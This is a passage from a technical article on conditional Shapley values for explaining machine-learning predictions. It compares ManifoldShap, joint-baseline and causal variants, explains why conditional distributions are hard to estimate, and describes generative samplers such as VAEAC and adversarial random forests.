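| Conditional | Draws them given the known values | A conditional sampler |
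| ManifoldShap | Draws them from rows of data and discards splices outside a chosen region | A classifier for the region |
| Joint baseline | Sets them to reference values and multiplies the output by the density there | A joint density for splices |
| Causal | Draws them as they would be if someone set the known features | A partial causal order and a conditional sampler |

*ManifoldShap*, the proposal of Taufiq and colleagues, keeps the interventional definition but restricts it to a region Z, usually an estimate of the data manifold. In the simplest setting, one makes splices as usual, asks a classifier g whether each one lies inside Z (1) or outside (0), and averages the model's output over those inside:

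v(S) ≈ Σ f(splice) g(splice) / Σ g(splice)

Conditional sampling is not necessary. One can define the region Z as the points where the data density exceeds a threshold, or as the smallest region that holds, for example, 99.9% of the data. A larger region brings the Shapley values closer to the marginal Shapley values, while a smaller one gives more protection against odd model behaviour off the data manifold.

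In the test with a correlation of 0.85, the second feature, which the function ignored, ranked first for 4% of points under ManifoldShap and for none under marginal sampling. Taufiq and colleagues then changed the function to depend on the second feature outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. Marginal sampling now ranked that feature first for more than half the points, and ManifoldShap for about 10%. The scoring counts any explanation that ranks the ignored feature first as a mistake, which presupposes the interventional view.

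The compromise weakens as features become more dependent. Suppose that two features are almost equal, f returns the first, and Z is a thin band around the line where they agree. If we know only that the second feature is 2, the surviving draws of the first are all close to 2, so the credit splits evenly between the features, as it does with conditional sampling. If the features are exactly equal and continuous, a splice has zero probability of landing on that line, so Z must have some width. A narrow Z also discards most of the draws.

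*Joint baseline* values come from Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. They replace the missing features with fixed reference values x′ and weight the output by how plausible the resulting input is:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) × p(x_S, x′_rest)

Here p is the joint density of the data. An implausible splice has a density near zero, so it has little influence. The method estimates p by training a classifier to tell real data from splices and converting its output into a density. On a set of images, this took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate regression, a second model trained to predict the conditional v(S) directly.

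Yeh and colleagues prove that this value function is the only one that satisfies their axioms, one of which is robustness to changes in f where data are rare. They argue that conditional values lack this robustness. The guarantee in the previous section assumes that two models have close outputs wherever real data lie, while Yeh and colleagues allow large differences where real data exist but are scarce. If the known values are themselves unusual, every way of completing them is rare, and the altered outputs can dominate the conditional average.

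They tested this on census data with a network they had biased by sex. They retrained it to reverse the effect of sex off the manifold while keeping the same prediction for over 99% of test points. The credit given to sex fell by more than half under two conditional methods but only slightly under the joint baseline. I would not put much weight on the conditional figures, because one method relied on the approximate density and 100 draws per coalition, and the other faced a different attack, in which they changed the surrogate regression and not the explained model.

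The main objection to joint baseline values is that they explain f × p, the model output multiplied by the data density, instead of f. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two independent standard normal features and f = exp(x1²/2). Multiplying by the density cancels x1, so the only feature the model uses gets no credit. This example is extreme because the average of f is infinite, but the credit is also wrong for the milder f = exp(x1²/4). Moving x1 from 0 to 2 then raises the output but lowers f × p, so x1 gets negative credit for raising the prediction. The credits also add up to a difference in f × p, not to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction.

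*Causal Shapley values*, by Heskes and colleagues, uses the do-operator to represent how the other features would change if someone set the known ones in the real world. Suppose again that a model uses only one of two correlated features. If the unused feature causes the used one, it gets the same credit as under conditional sampling, which was 0.9 in the earlier example. It gets none if the used feature causes it or if a third factor causes both. This seems to me the most satisfying answer to the unused-feature objection, because it distinguishes a root cause from a mere correlate.

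Heskes and colleagues illustrate causal Shapley values with a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, which reflects that 13 degrees is cool for early October and mild for December. Heskes and colleagues appeal to psychological theories of how people assign causes, but they did not test the explanations on users and say that such studies are needed.

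Unlike conditional sampling, the method requires the user to supply a partial causal order, such as season before weather. For features that share a place in the order, the user must also specify whether they influence one another or have a common cause. A theorem then turns each intervention into a product of ordinary conditional distributions, which must still be sampled. Heskes and colleagues did this by adapting the software that Aas, Jullum and Løland had written for conditional values, assuming that the features follow a normal distribution.

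### Whether conditional values are wanted and whether one can estimate them

Much of the criticism confuses whether conditional Shapley values are worth having with whether anyone can compute them accurately. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes an "ongoing debate" about when to use each kind of Shapley value, and lists the difficulty of estimation as a disadvantage of the conditional kind.

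A test by Sundararajan and Najmi shows how easily the effects of the conditional definition can be confused with estimation errors. They fitted a lasso regression to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. The definition prescribes some of this credit when features are correlated. But they had estimated each conditional average from the patients whose known values matched exactly, and with continuous measurements there is often no second patient who matches. If any one feature is enough to single out the patient, v(S) equals the full prediction as soon as one feature is known, and every feature gets the same credit whatever the model does. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical credit. Including near matches removed the problem, but the credits then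 depended on how near a match had to be.

A better imputer would fix the identical credits. It would not remove the credit for unused features that are correlated with body mass index, since a perfect sampler would produce that too. It also would not stop the extra column from changing every feature's share, or the model from having different explanations in two cities. Better generative models are, however, relevant to the six hours of computing in the leukaemia example and to the need for a separate distribution for every coalition.

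Compromises such as ManifoldShap and the joint baseline appeal partly because they don't need a conditional sampler. That advantage shrinks as samplers become more accurate and require less computation. Causal Shapley values also benefit from better samplers, because they need draws from the same kind of distribution.

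## Why the conditional distribution was out of reach

The most direct way to estimate v_cond(S) is to find the rows that match the input on every feature in S, run the explained model on them and average the predictions. This requires no assumption about how the features are related, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* notes that the estimate becomes exact as the number of matching rows goes to infinity. In real data sets, however, no matching rows remain once S contains more than a handful of features.

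### Too few matching rows

Suppose a data set has 30,000 rows and its features are independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1. Every additional known feature halves the number of rows that match, so with k known features one can expect 30,000 / 2^k of them:

| Known features | Expected matching rows |
|---|---|
| 5 | 938 |
| 10 | 29 |
| 15 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.03 |

A dataset would need about 105 million rows for the expected number of matches on 20 features to reach 100. Matches are rarer when features have more values. If each feature has five equally common values, the expected number of matches drops below one at the seventh known feature. If a feature is continuous, the probability that another row has exactly the same value is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi ran into this problem with their diabetes data.

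The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. In a model with 20 coin-toss features, a quarter of the weight therefore falls on coalitions that already have 15 or more members when the feature being explained joins, and the expected number of matches for these coalitions is below one.

Correlation between features helps a little. People who give the same answer to one question tend to give the same answers to related ones, so a typical case has more matches than you would expect from the table. An unusual case still has few or none. Frye and colleagues did use matching to analyse a drug-use survey, but it had only ten yes-or-no features.

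The number of distributions is another obstacle. Every coalition except the empty and the full one needs its own, so M features require 2^M − 2 distributions, or 1,048,574 for 20 features.

### Averaging over similar rows

If exact matches are too rare, one can use near matches. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone who is 5.879 feet tall could be compared with everyone within 0.025 feet of that height. Aas, Jullum and Løland's method in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* has no sharp limit of this kind and instead gives more weight to rows that are more similar. It works as follows for each coalition S:

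1. Measure how far each training row is from the input, using only the features in S. The measure is a scaled Mahalanobis distance, which judges differences relative to how much the features vary and allows for their correlations.
2. Turn each distance D into a weight, exp(−D² / 2σ²). The number σ, called the *bandwidth*, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
3. Sort the rows by weight and keep the top ones until they hold a chosen share of the total weight, such as 95%.
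4. Fill in the missing features from each row kept, run the explained model and take the weighted average of its outputs.

The filled-in inputs are still splices, but they join cases that resemble each other on the known features. The bandwidth is difficult to choose. In the earlier example of two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, the model returns x1 and we know only that x2 = 2, so the correct average is 1.8. If we leave out the cut-off in step 3, the expected estimate for a large data set is 1.8 / (1 + σ²). The last column below shows roughly how many equally weighted rows would give the same precision.

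| Bandwidth σ | Estimate of v(S) | Effective rows per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.78 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 145 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 445 |
| Very large | 0 | 1,000 |

A narrow bandwidth gives nearly the right answer on average, but the estimate is noisy because it uses few rows. A very wide bandwidth weights all rows equally, which turns the method into marginal sampling.

A large data set solves this problem when only one feature is known, but not when many are, because even the nearest rows are then far from the input. Suppose the features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a box around the input must contain 1% of the rows. With one known feature, the box has to cover 1% of that feature's range. With ten, it has to cover 63% of the range of each, and with twenty, 79%. Rows that count as similar on twenty features can therefore differ greatly from the input on any of them.

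The Mahalanobis distance also requires numerical features. One can recode a categorical feature such as occupation as 0-or-1 columns, but this adds dimensions. Another option is a distance designed for mixed data, such as Gower's.

Researchers still use methods of this type. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies Shapley values in which some features must come before others. One of its experiments needed conditional averages for a neural network that predicts income from 12 census features. For each coalition, the researchers took the 100 training rows nearest to the input on the known features and filled in the missing features from those rows. That is about 0.3% of the training set, which held three quarters of the 45,222 people in the data. But the method always uses 100 neighbours, however far away they are, and the resulting average doesn't show whether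 they were close.

### Assuming a shape for the data

A different approach is to assume that the data follow a distribution whose conditional distributions are easy to calculate. The usual choice is the multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Its parameters are the mean μ of each feature and a matrix Σ of variances and covariances, both of which one can estimate from the training data. Given the known values x_S, the missing features also follow a normal distribution, with

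mean = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_rest,rest − Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ Σ_S,rest

Here Σ_S,S contains the covariances among the known features, Σ_rest,S those between the missing and known features, and so on. The first formula is a linear regression of the missing features on the known ones, and the second gives the variation the regression leaves unexplained. In the two-feature example, the formulas give the same mean of 1.8 and variance of 0.19 as before.

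Assuming that the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution removes the need to estimate each conditional distribution separately. For 20 features, all 1,048,574 conditional distributions follow from 230 numbers, which are 20 means, 20 variances and 190 covariances. Every row of the data contributes to these estimates, so there is no need to find rows that match the known feature values.

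This method is biased when the data are not normal. Its formulas make the average of each missing feature a linear function of the known ones, and they keep the remaining variation the same whatever the known values are. Sampled incomes would then vary as much among 19-year-old students as among 50-year-old executives, and some of the students would probably get a negative income. The method also can't handle categories unless one first recodes them as numbers.

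The Gaussian method can miss a relationship completely. Suppose x1 follows a standard normal distribution and x2 = x1². The two features are uncorrelated because large values of x2 occur equally often with positive and negative x1. If x2 = 4, x1 must be −2 or 2. But the method uses only the covariance, which is zero, so it draws x1 from its overall distribution, as marginal sampling does. Nearly all of these draws are impossible given x2 = 4.

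How much this matters depends on the model being explained. A linear model's average prediction equals its prediction at the average input, so only the conditional means have to be right. In the last example, the Gaussian method correctly gives x1 a conditional mean of 0, so a linear model's v(S) would be correct even though the draws are not. For a model that returns x1², v(S) should be 4, but the Gaussian draws give 1.

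*A Comparative Study* also tries two other families of distributions with convenient conditional distributions. The Burr distribution applies only to positive data. The generalised hyperbolic distribution can take any real values and includes the t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Both are harder to fit than the normal distribution.

### Copulas

Aas, Jullum and Løland proposed a second method for features that are far from normal. A *copula* describes how features depend on one another, separately from how each feature is distributed on its own. Their method takes the individual distributions from the data and assumes a normal distribution only for the dependence. It has three steps:

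1. Convert each value to a normal score, u_j = Φ⁻¹(F_j(x_j)). F_j(x_j) is the share of training rows with a value of feature j no higher than x_j, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An income at the 90th percentile, for example, gets a score of 1.28.
2. Treat the scores as multivariate normal, and use the Gaussian formulas to draw scores for the missing features given the known scores.
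3. Convert the drawn scores back to the original scale with x_j = F_j⁻¹(Φ(u_j)). If the score drawn for debt is −0.5, the debt filled in is at the 31st percentile of the debts in the data.

Step 3 uses the distribution of the actual data, so the draws have the right skew and range, with no negative incomes if the data have none. The dependence is still restricted, because each pair of features has a single correlation between its scores. This method also fails on the example with x2 = x1². Converting to scores keeps the order of the x2 values, but positive and negative x1 are still equally likely for each of them, so the correlation between the scores is also zero.

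A *vine copula* is more flexible. It builds the joint distribution out of many two-feature copulas, each with its own shape, so one pair of features can have a curved relationship and another a straight one. *A Comparative Study* cites a 2021 paper by Aas, Nagler and co-authors that uses vine copulas for Shapley values. But vine copulas are complex. A full vine for 20 features has 190 two-feature copulas to fit, most of which describe how two features are related once others are known. To keep this manageable, people usually assume that the shape of such a relationship doesn't change with the values of those other features. A vine also arranges the features in a particular structure, and sampling the missing features is simple only when the known ones come first in it. A Shapley calculation needs many different coalitions, and many of them don't fit the arrangement.

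### One tree for every coalition

Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas proposed a method in 2020 that assumes no particular distribution and handles both numerical and categorical features. According to *A Comparative Study*, the method fits a *conditional inference tree* for each coalition, which predicts all the missing features jointly from the known ones.

The algorithm uses significance tests to choose which known feature to split on, then picks where to split it. It keeps splitting until a stopping rule applies, such as when no remaining relationship is statistically significant. To explain a prediction, the method follows the known values down the tree to a leaf, draws K training rows from that leaf with replacement, and uses their values for the missing features. Because each row's values stay together, the draws preserve the relationships among the missing features.

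The tree splits only on the known features that appear to matter in the data, so the method doesn't require rows that match on all of them. However, it treats all cases in a leaf alike. Suppose one leaf in the two-feature example contains every row with x2 above 1.5. The average x1 in that leaf is about 1.74, close to the correct 1.8 for x2 = 2. But at x2 = 3 the estimate is still 1.74, when it should be 2.7. More data would allow finer leaves. With little data, the tests may find no significant splits, and a tree without splits gives the same result as marginal sampling.

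With M features, the method also needs a new tree for each of the 2^M − 2 coalitions, or 1,022 trees for 10 features and over a million for 20. If each tree took a tenth of a second to fit, 20 features would take 29 hours. Sampling 2,000 coalitions instead would reduce this to under four minutes, and the same trees can be reused for every prediction. But a fixed sample covers a smaller share of the coalitions as the number of features grows.

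It was also hard to tell which of these estimators to trust. Chen and colleagues note that the true conditional averages are unknown except in very simple cases, such as artificial data drawn from a normal distribution. On artificial data, *A Comparative Study* found that methods assuming a distribution were generally the most accurate when the assumption was nearly right, but with real data it is hard to know in advance whether it is.

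### Hardness when the distribution is known

Even if the distribution were known perfectly, computing the exact Shapley values directly would require combining 2^M values of v(S). *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* examines whether they can be computed more efficiently, and the answer depends on both the distribution and the explained model.

The simplest case is a *fully factorised* distribution, in which all features are independent and marginal and conditional values are the same. Here the paper proves that computing the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average prediction, apart from a factor that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The idea of the proof is easiest to see when every feature is 0 or 1 and the input being explained is all ones. Choose a positive number z and form a random coalition by making each feature known with probability z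 / (1 + z). Features that are not known are drawn from their usual distribution. The average output over this whole process is

E_z[f] = Σ over all S of z^|S| v(S) / (1 + z)^M

Because the features are independent, the left-hand side is the average prediction when feature j equals 1 with probability (p_j + z) / (1 + z) instead of its usual p_j. Computing it for M + 1 different values of z gives M + 1 linear equations. Their unknowns are the sums of v(S) over all coalitions of each size, and the Shapley formula uses only these sums. To get a particular feature's credit, one solves the equations for the other features twice, with that feature set first to 1 and then to 0. This requires a number of averages proportional to M, rather than 2^M values of v(S).

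When features are independent, average predictions are easy to compute for linear regressions and decision trees, and therefore so are exact Shapley values. But for logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid activations, computing the average prediction is #P-hard even with independent features, so computing exact Shapley values is too.

The second case is *naive Bayes*, one of the simplest models of dependent features. The features depend on a shared class variable and are independent once the class is known, as when several symptoms all depend on whether a patient has a certain disease. The paper shows that computing exact Shapley values is intractable in this case even for trivial classifiers, and also for linear and logistic regression.

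Each v(S) can be easy to compute in this setting. For example, a model might return 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. If the coalition contains only symptoms, v(S) is then the probability of disease given those symptoms, and its log odds are a constant plus one term per known symptom. Adding up these probabilities over all the coalitions is hard. The trick with z no longer works, because learning one symptom changes the probabilities of the others.

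In the third case, the distribution is the *empirical* one, which divides all the probability equally among the rows of a data set. Now v(S) is the average over exactly matching rows, which a computer can find in one pass through the data. Computing the Shapley values is still #P-hard, as mentioned earlier in connection with TreeSHAP.

These are worst-case results about exact answers. They mean that no method is likely to be fast for every input as the number of features grows. A model with 15 features is still manageable, since it has only 32,768 coalitions, and the results don't rule out good approximations. For example, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's random-order method can use conditional draws, filling in the missing features once just before a feature arrives and once just after. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average of about 3,000 differences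 between the two predictions is within 0.05 of the true value with 95% probability, regardless of the number of features. This works for logistic regression with independent features and for the naive Bayes and empirical distributions, because drawing from them is easy. With 10,000 features, an error of 0.05 may be too large to be useful, since most features will have much smaller credits.

Dependence between features doesn't always rule out an exact calculation either. Suppose the features form a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each feature depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, and each has a limited number of possible values. The known features then split the chain into independent stretches. If the explained model is a decision tree, the probability of reaching a given leaf is a product with one factor for each stretch. With M features there are only about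 M²/2 possible stretches, so one can compute each factor once, then move along the chain and add up the products over all coalitions of a given size. The total work grows as a power of M, not as 2^M. Naive Bayes doesn't allow this separation, because an unknown class links all the features. A Markov chain is a more natural assumption for a time series than for a loan application, where the features have no obvious order.

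The hardness results also assume that the distribution is known, so they don't cover how to learn it from data. In the sampling argument above, the only difficult step for real data is drawing the missing features from the right distribution.

### The view in 2020

In their 2020 paper, Frye and colleagues described the conditional distribution as "not empirically accessible" in practice when the data are high-dimensional or the features take many values. They also wrote that the matching and kernel methods of the time did not scale to complex data. One of their examples was an image of a handwritten digit, which in the usual 784-pixel format has about 10^236 coalitions. A 95% box around a few hundred known pixels would contain no other image.

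Conditional sampling could be difficult even when there were few coalitions. In *SHAP-XRT*, Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) link Shapley values to statistical tests of whether a feature matters, and their theory uses conditional sampling throughout. In one experiment, they explained a network that detects malaria-infected cells in microscope images of blood, each 1,200 by 1,600 pixels. They used the four quadrants of each image as the features, which gave only 16 coalitions, so they did not need to sample coalitions. But they hid quadrants by filling them with an unconditional average over the training images, which they described as common practice. A conditional version would have required realistic blood cells for the hidden quadrants that fit with the visible ones.

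Frye and colleagues' judgement applied to methods that estimate each conditional distribution directly from rows of data. They proposed instead training a single neural network on examples with randomly hidden features, so that what it learns from one coalition can help with the others.

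## Generative models that fill in any subset of features

A generative model learns a distribution from data and can draw new examples from it. Most learn either the distribution of complete rows or a single conditional distribution, such as that of face photographs given hair length. Conditional Shapley values need a different conditional distribution for every coalition. In *Variational Autoencoder with Arbitrary Conditioning*, Ivanov, Figurnov and Vetrov (2018) trained a single neural network to learn all of them. They wanted to fill gaps in tables and restore hidden parts of images, but the same network can draw the missing features for v_cond.

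### Training with randomly hidden features

The training procedure repeats four steps:

1. Take a row of the training data.
2. Choose at random which of its features to hide.
3. Give the model the remaining values and have it output a distribution for the hidden ones.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to make the true hidden values more probable under that distribution.

Over many repetitions, this maximises the average of log p(x_rest | x_S) over rows and coalitions. For any single coalition, the average is highest when p is the true conditional distribution. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training would find all the conditional distributions, provided every coalition has some chance of being sampled. With limited data and flexibility, better accuracy on some coalitions can mean worse accuracy on others, and the model will usually be most accurate for the coalitions it trains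 on most.

The kernel and tree methods estimate each coalition's distribution separately. A generative model uses one set of parameters for all coalitions, so what it learns about income given age and education also helps it predict income given age, education and debt. One can also hide a row's M features in 2^M ways, so 100 rows with 10 features provide 102,400 different training examples. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2021), in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, cite this to explain how they could train a network with 18,724 parameters on as few as 100 rows, whereas the Gaussian method has only 65 parameters for 10 features. The extra examples help much less than new rows would, though, because they all describe the same 100 cases.

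A neural network needs an input of fixed length, so we replace the hidden values with zeros and add a *mask*, a list of 0s and 1s that marks which features are hidden. The mask lets the network distinguish a hidden income from an income of zero.

### The latent variable and the three networks

The values sampled for the missing features must be consistent with each other and with the known features. Suppose we know only a person's age, and a network outputs one distribution for income and another for mortgage debt. If we sample from the two separately, we may pair a low income with a very large mortgage, an unlikely combination even though each value is plausible for that age.

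A *variational autoencoder* uses a *latent variable*, z, a short list of numbers that represents what the features have in common. One network, the *decoder*, turns z into a distribution for each feature. Another, the *encoder*, turns a row of data into a distribution over the values of z that could have produced it. Once z is fixed, each feature can be drawn separately, and the features still fit together because they all depend on the same z.

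The variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning, or VAEAC, has three networks:

- The *masked encoder*, r(z | x_S), receives only the known values and the mask. It outputs a normal distribution for z.
- The *decoder*, p(x_rest | z, x_S), receives z, the known values and the mask. It outputs a distribution for each missing feature.
- The *full encoder*, q(z | x, S), receives the complete row and the mask. It is necessary only during training.

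The masked encoder and the decoder together define the conditional distribution:

p(x_rest | x_S) = ∫ p(x_rest | z, x_S) r(z | x_S) dz

The earlier example of two correlated normal features shows how this works. Let z follow a standard normal distribution, and let each feature equal √0.9 × z plus its own noise with variance 0.1. Both features then have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If we know only that x2 = 2, the correct masked encoder outputs a normal distribution for z with mean 1.897 and variance 0.1. The decoder then draws x1 with mean 0.949z and variance 0.1. Over many draws, x1 has mean 0.949 × 1.897 = 1.8 and variance 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, which matches the Gaussian formulas.

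Unlike those formulas, VAEAC does not require the data to be normal. Each z gives a normal distribution for x_rest, but averaging over all values of z mixes infinitely many of these distributions, and such a mixture can approximate any smooth density. The Gaussian and copula methods failed on the earlier example with x2 = x1² and x2 = 4, but a decoder can map positive values of z to values of x1 near 2 and negative ones to values near −2.

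### What training maximises

The integral over z is too hard to compute for a neural network, so training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

log p(x_rest | x_S) ≥ E_q[ log p(x_rest | z, x_S) ] − KL( q(z | x, S) ‖ r(z | x_S) )

The first term measures reconstruction. The full encoder generates values of z from the complete row, and the term is high if the decoder assigns high probability to the true hidden values given z.

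The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. It keeps the full encoder close to the masked encoder. Without it, the full encoder could copy the hidden values into z, and the decoder could learn to extract them. The model would then give excellent reconstructions in training but fail when used for explanations, because the masked encoder does not receive the hidden values.

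In the two-feature example, suppose both features equal 2 and we hide x1. The correct full encoder gives z a mean of 1.997 and a variance of 0.053, which is narrower than the masked encoder's distribution because x1 adds information about z. The reconstruction term is −0.06 and the divergence is 0.13, so the bound is −0.19, which is exactly the log density of x1 = 2 under a normal distribution with mean 1.8 and variance 0.19. An imperfect full encoder would lower the bound by the divergence between its output and the true distribution of z given the complete row.

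Training by gradient descent requires differentiating with respect to the full encoder's parameters, even though z is random. The standard solution is to write z = μ + σε, where the encoder outputs μ and σ, and all the randomness comes from ε, which is standard normal noise that doesn't depend on the parameters.

Ivanov and colleagues added a weak penalty on large values of the masked encoder's means and standard deviations, which could otherwise grow without limit because nothing in the bound fixes the scale of z. They also connected the layers of the masked encoder directly to those of the decoder. These *skip connections* carry local detail, such as the exact shade of the pixels next to a gap, and leave z to represent the overall picture.

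### Drawing the missing features

To estimate v(S) for one prediction with a trained VAEAC, one proceeds as follows:

1. Give the masked encoder the known values and the mask, and obtain a mean and standard deviation for each component of z.
2. Draw K values of z.
3. Pass each z through the decoder with the known values, which gives K sets of distributions for the missing features.
4. Draw one value for each missing feature from each set.
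5. Combine these draws with the known values, run the explained model on the K completed inputs and average the outputs.

Olsen and colleagues used K = 250 and a latent variable with eight components. Step 4 is easy to get wrong because many applications of autoencoders use the decoder's mean instead of drawing a sample. The mean is fine for a single best guess, but using it here removes part of the variation that v(S) is supposed to average over.

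### Tables with numbers and categories

Many tables contain both numerical and categorical features. The Gaussian and kernel methods require an occupation feature with ten categories to be recoded as ten 0-or-1 columns, each of which becomes a separate player in the Shapley calculation. A Gaussian sampler may also draw values that correspond to no occupation or to several at once.

Olsen and colleagues use the 0-or-1 coding only inside the encoders, so a categorical feature such as occupation remains one feature with one Shapley value. For a categorical feature, the decoder outputs one score per category and converts the scores into probabilities, which are then used to draw a single category. For a numerical feature, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The reconstruction term is the sum of the log probabilities of the true categories and the log densities of the true numerical values.

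Olsen and colleagues applied VAEAC to a random forest that predicts the age of abalones. The data include each animal's sex, recorded as female, male or infant. An earlier study with vine copulas had dropped this feature because its method could not handle categories. But for one of the three animals they examined in detail, sex had the largest absolute Shapley value, both with VAEAC and with conditional inference trees.

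VAEAC can also train on rows with blank values, such as a survey question a customer skipped. It always treats a blank value as hidden and leaves it out of the reconstruction term, since there is no true value to compare with. The full encoder receives a second mask to distinguish blanks from values hidden on purpose. Training on incomplete rows is useful for explaining models that accept them, such as XGBoost, because the sampler can learn from the same rows as the model.

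### Which features to hide

The simplest scheme hides each feature with probability 1/2, so every coalition is equally likely. However, most coalitions are of medium size, whereas the Shapley formula gives every size the same total weight. For 50 features, the difference is extreme:

| Known features | Share of random masks | Share of Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.0003% | 20% |
| 10–19 | 5.9% | 20% |
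| 20–29 | 83.9% | 20% |
| 30–39 | 10.1% | 20% |
| 40–49 | 0.001% | 20% |

In 200 passes through 5,000 rows, the model would train on only about three examples with fewer than ten known features, so its draws for small coalitions would depend almost entirely on what it had learned from larger ones. Ivanov and colleagues note more generally that the masks in training need to resemble the masks in use.

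With many features, one computes Shapley values from only a sample of coalitions, so Olsen and colleagues draw that sample before training the model. They used 1,000 coalitions in their tests. During training, they hide features to match the sampled coalitions, using each coalition in proportion to how often it appears in the sample. This made the Shapley values much more accurate in simulations with 50 or more numerical features. But the model never trains on coalitions outside the sample, so someone who later wants different ones may have to train it again.

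### Adding a masked encoder to an ordinary autoencoder

Frye and colleagues started with an ordinary variational autoencoder, whose decoder receives only z, and added a masked encoder trained to match the full encoder's output from the known features alone. Their decoder reproduces all the features of a row, whereas VAEAC's decoder takes the known values as inputs and only has to produce the missing ones.

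All information from the known features about the missing ones therefore has to pass through z. In the experiments, z had 2 components for the abalone data, 4 for the drug survey, 8 for the census and 16 for the handwritten digits. A small z makes the model learn the few directions in which the data vary, which fits the idea of a data manifold, but it can also lose detail. For example, a missing body mass index can be calculated exactly from known height and weight, but a decoder that receives only a rough summary of them cannot recover it exactly.

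Frye and colleagues' training objective adds a third term to the two in the VAEAC bound, which pulls the full encoder towards a standard normal distribution. This term has a similar purpose to Ivanov and colleagues' weak penalty, but it also makes nearby values of z correspond to similar rows. Frye and colleagues also let the masked encoder output a mixture of normal distributions, so that the known features could be consistent with two separate groups of z values. A single component worked better than two on all four data sets.

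*Posterior Matching for Arbitrary Conditioning* (Strauss and Oliva, 2022) takes a similar approach with many kinds of autoencoder, including ones with discrete or layered latent variables. The method lets an existing autoencoder condition on any subset of features without changing the autoencoder itself. Strauss and Oliva report results comparable to or better than those of specialised models such as VAEAC.

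### Adversarial random forests

Neural networks take effort to tune, and tree-based methods often suit tabular data better. In 2023, Watson and co-authors introduced the *adversarial random forest*, a generative model made of decision trees. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how much a model's error grows when conditional draws replace one feature's values. This gives each feature a single importance score for the whole data set rather than Shapley values, but v_cond requires the same kind of draws.

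Fitting the forest takes three steps:

1. Shuffle each column of the data separately, which keeps the individual values but destroys the relationships between features. Train a random forest to tell the real rows from the shuffled ones. The useful splits are those that pick up relationships in the real data.
2. If the forest is right more than half the time, create new artificial rows from it. For each row, pick a leaf and draw every feature separately from the values found there. Then train a new forest to tell these rows from the real ones.
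3. Repeat until the forest is right no more than half the time.

The method then treats the features as independent within each leaf. The density of a complete row is

p(x) = Σ_l π_l × Π_j p_lj(x_j)

where π_l is the share of real rows in leaf l and p_lj is the distribution of feature j within that leaf.

To condition on known features, one changes only the weights of the leaves. Each leaf's new weight is proportional to π_l multiplied by the probability, or density, of the known values in that leaf:

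π_l′ = π_l × Π_{j in S} p_lj(x_j) / Σ_m π_m × Π_{j in S} p_mj(x_j)

One then picks a leaf according to the new weights and draws each missing feature from that leaf's distributions. Unlike a conditional inference tree, the same forest can be used for every coalition.

The six-row counterexample to TreeSHAP shows why the new weights matter. A split on x1 gives two leaves with three rows each. Two of the three rows in the x1 = 0 leaf have x2 = 0, as does one of the three in the other leaf. Given x2 = 0, the new weights for the two leaves are therefore the correct 2/3 and 1/3, whereas TreeSHAP gives each leaf 1/2.

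The most important setting is the minimum number of rows per leaf. Large leaves mix dissimilar cases, so the draws lose some of the relationships between features and become more like marginal draws. Smaller leaves preserve these relationships better, but each contains only a narrow range of values. Blesch and colleagues present this setting as a way to choose a measure between marginal and conditional importance, but when the goal is to estimate v_cond, incomplete conditioning introduces error.

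The stopping rule also doesn't guarantee that the features within a leaf are independent. The forest may be right only half the time because no dependence remains, or because there are too few rows to detect it. In the second case, drawing the features separately breaks the relationships between them.

### Autoregressive models, flows and energy models

An *autoregressive* model fills in the missing features one at a time. The Universal Marginalizer, which Douglas and co-authors proposed in 2017, is a network trained with random masks to predict each missing feature separately. To draw several features that fit together, one draws the first, adds it to the known values, runs the network again to draw the second, and so on. For example, with x2 and x3 known,

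p(x1, x4, x5 | x2, x3) = p(x4 | x2, x3) × p(x1 | x2, x3, x4) × p(x5 | x1, x2, x3, x4)

Each draw depends on all the earlier ones, so the details fit together well. On images of handwritten digits, Ivanov and colleagues found that this model gave the hidden pixels a higher likelihood than VAEAC did. But it took a second to draw 100 samples, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for VAEAC, because it draws pixels one at a time. This disadvantage is smaller for a table with only ten missing features. The network also needs a suitable formula for the distribution of each single feature, and there is no obvious one for a numerical feature whose distribution has many peaks. The order of drawing can also affect the result, since the network's separate predictions need not be consistent with one another.

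A *normalizing flow* transforms simple random noise into data through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, one can calculate the exact density of any data point and train on it directly, without a lower bound. ACFlow is a flow that can condition on any subset of features. *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition (2024)* credits it with avoiding both the blurred samples of VAEAC and *mode collapse*, in which a model produces only some of the kinds of cases found in the data. For Shapley values, the exact density is useful mainly for training and for comparing samplers on held-out data, because estimating v(S) requires only samples. But the need for reversible steps restricts the design of the network. Categorical features and features linked by an exact equation don't fit naturally into a smooth reversible transformation.

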